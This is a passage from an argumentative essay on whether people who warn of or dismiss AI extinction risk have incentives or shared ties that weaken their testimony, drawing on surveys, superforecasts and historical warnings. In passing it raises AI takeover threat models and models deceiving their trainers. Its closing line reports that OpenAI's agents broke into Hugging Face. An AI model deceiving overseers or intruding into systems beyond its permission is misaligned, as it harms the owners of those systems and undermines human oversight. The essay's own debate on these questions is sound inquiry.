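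Yann LeCun's incentives are harder to classify. While he was Meta's chief AI scientist, he called AI doomism nearly "indistinguishable from an apocalyptic religion", as Techdirt records, and his employer stood to lose from rules against open models. He left Meta around the end of 2025 and founded a company to develop a different kind of AI, so he now has a reason to say that large language models are a dead end. He has expressed much the same view of extinction under both sets of incentives, which suggests that he believes it. People who kept warning of catastrophe after changing jobs deserve the same credit.

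Academic critics often have no financial stake, but they compete for grants and attention with those who warn of catastrophe. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) describes researchers who study AI's current harms and feel that extinction has taken over the conversation and drawn money away from their work. Some of them also say that companies punished employees for raising such harms. These researchers would benefit if people stopped talking about extinction, whether or not the danger is real.

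SMC Spain's *Artificial intelligence, its 'superpowers' and the doomsday narrative* (2026) describes a September 2026 briefing at which three Spanish academics discussed the warnings. Ramón López de Mántaras, an emeritus professor, saw them as marketing, distraction and an attempt to avoid responsibility. Senén Barro, who directs a university research centre, said there was no basis for claiming that humanity is "on the brink of an existential risk". He also complained that governments had neglected public investment in academic AI research, and such investment could benefit a centre like his. Even so, Barro thought AI had become capable enough to make cybersecurity a serious worry, and López de Mántaras wanted developers to build more specific and controllable systems.

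People who warn that AI could be catastrophic have more varied incentives than people who dismiss the danger. Among those with money at stake, almost everyone who dismisses it seems to profit from doing so, while some who warn of it could lose by speaking up. Dismissals from chip makers and investors are therefore nearly worthless as evidence.

### Worried people join AI companies

Coxon claims that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone. Many of them believed this before they were hired, though the claim sounds as if they learned it on the job. Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind in 2010, told users of the forum LessWrong in 2011 that AI was his number one risk for the century. Some founders of OpenAI and Anthropic had similar fears and recruited others who shared them.

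Suppose that 500 out of 10,000 young researchers fear extinction from AI. A fifth of those 500 join frontier developers because they want to influence the technology, while 2 per cent of the other 9,500 join. The developers then have 100 worried employees out of 290, or 34 per cent, compared with 5 per cent of the profession, even though nobody has learned anything frightening at work.

The worried employees may be right, but because of selection, a count of them mainly reflects who applied for the jobs. People who changed their minds after they arrived are more informative. Hinton spent ten years at Google and became alarmed near the end, so a desire to work among worried people can't explain his fear. Surveying employees about extinction before they joined, and again two years later, would provide better evidence than any number of resignations.

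Journalists then choose among the people who are willing to talk, and they usually prefer the dramatic ones. The public also interprets the numbers differently from insiders. Axios observes that inside an AI company a 10 per cent chance of doom can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty, whereas to outsiders it sounds like an aircraft maker's safety chief telling passengers that its next generation of planes has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe. Readers may therefore think that many insiders have calculated a danger they have only declined to rule out.

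### The same books, forums and donors

The people giving these warnings are less independent than the rivalry between their employers suggests. Altman's 2015 posts recommended Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, and in the second he thanked people who had read his drafts, including Dario Amodei, then a researcher at the Chinese company Baidu; Luke Muehlhauser, who ran Yudkowsky's institute; and Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy. Altman and Amodei led competing companies when they both warned the Security Council in 2026, but they had been discussing the danger with each other since at least 2015.

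Many of the same people have financial ties to one another. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund paid for their survey. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, is a main donor to Open Philanthropy, and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, is a main donor to the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Both men invested in Anthropic in 2021. Grace and colleagues thank Tallinn, Daniel Kokotajlo, Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, and Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, for their help with the research. The Future of Life Institute also supported the survey of national security experts.

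AI Impacts replies that funding for such work is easy to find, so it has little reason to please anyone, and that much of the money went to paying respondents 50 dollars each to make the sample less biased. This is a reasonable defence of the answers, but donors have more influence over which questions get asked. The University College London team had public money, according to UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Visions, values, voices* (2025), but it had preferences too. O'Donovan and colleagues study science and society, objected to asking researchers for probabilities of doom, and concluded that the public and researchers need more dialogue. Both teams chose questions their own fields consider important and got answers their own sides like to quote.

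The warners also tend to have similar backgrounds. Bristow and colleagues report the criticism that people who focus on AI extinction are mostly highly educated, affluent, secular white men, and may overlook dangers that others would notice. Nature's editorial *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* objects that talk of doomsday lets a homogeneous group of executives and technologists dominate the debate. Such a group lacks the social diversity Miller asks for. But many sceptics in the industry are also wealthy, secular men with computer science degrees, so this shared background alone can't explain why some people in the industry fear extinction and others don't.

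Learning from the same book doesn't necessarily lead people to the same mistake, either. Most physicists learned from the same few textbooks, and we don't trust their agreement about gravity any less, because experiments would have exposed a serious error. People who warn about AI have had fewer chances to discover such an error. They can test whether a model deceives its trainers, but nobody can run an experiment on whether a superhuman machine would exterminate people.

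### Warnings from before there was an industry

People feared that machines would take over long before anyone owned shares in OpenAI. In 1863 the novelist Samuel Butler wrote to a New Zealand newspaper that machines were evolving and would one day rule over people. Turing made the same prediction in 1951. In 1960 Norbert Wiener argued in Science that people had better be sure the purpose they gave a machine was the one they really wanted, because it might act too quickly for them to interfere in time. Five years later the statistician I. J. Good wrote that an ultraintelligent machine would design still better machines and would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

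None of these men was selling an AI product, and most had reasons to be enthusiastic. Turing and Good helped to create computing, and Wiener founded cybernetics, the study of control in machines and animals. Yudkowsky founded his institute in 2000 to speed up the creation of superhuman AI, and changed its purpose after he decided that such a machine would probably be dangerous. He built a career on that warning only after he had changed his mind.

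The fear is older than the industry, but this does not show that the danger is real. Turing and Wiener reasoned from general principles about machines that did not exist, and could not have known how a large language model would behave. These early writers were also not entirely independent of one another, since Good had worked under Turing as a codebreaker during the war. Later writers took up their arguments, Bostrom collected many of them in his book, and Altman and Musk read it. This history shows that today's warners did not invent the idea for money, but it also explains how they all came to share it.

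Wiener's argument has at least persuaded people outside that circle. Grace and colleagues asked researchers about Stuart Russell's modern version of it, in which advanced AI gives people exactly what they ask for rather than what they want. Of those who responded, 54 per cent called it a very important problem or one of the most important in the field. Most did not think it more valuable to work on than other problems, but they were judging a specific argument, and few had made a career of it.

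### Who is left

A listener who ignored everyone who could gain from a warning would have to exclude company heads and their employees, shareholders, safety researchers, campaigners, their donors, and professors whose centres depend on those donations. Bengio would be excluded because he leads a safety nonprofit. Hinton is a closer case, but his warnings have made him much more famous. Friars and admirals would remain, but most of what they know about AI came from people the listener had already excluded.

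The best remaining witnesses for the danger are ordinary researchers who answered a survey. AI Impacts found that even those who had hardly thought about the subject gave extinction or permanent disempowerment a median probability of 5 per cent. These researchers are competent in AI and could not expect their answers to get them quoted in the press. But they answered quickly, in 2023, and few of them had studied the question.

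The same test excludes chip makers, startup investors, Meta's executives, LeCun, and academics who want the money that now goes to studying extinction. López de Mántaras, who is retired, probably passes it. So do the 42 per cent of researchers in the 2023 survey who put the chance of an extremely bad outcome below 5 per cent.

Superforecasters may be the most useful remaining group, because nobody pays them more for a frightening forecast and their reputations depend on being right. In 2022 their median estimate of extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.38 per cent, about an eighth of the AI experts' figure in the same study. But in the 2026 forecasts, the median superforecaster gave a 70 per cent chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do 100 billion dollars of damage by 2050. The median expert gave 62 per cent, and the public gave 35 per cent.

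People with little to gain mostly agree that AI could do serious harm, but disagree about whether extinction is a remote or substantial possibility. But a listener who ignores everyone with a stake also ignores nearly everyone who has worked with an unreleased model. The researchers and superforecasters gave those estimates of extinction in 2022 and 2023, years before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.
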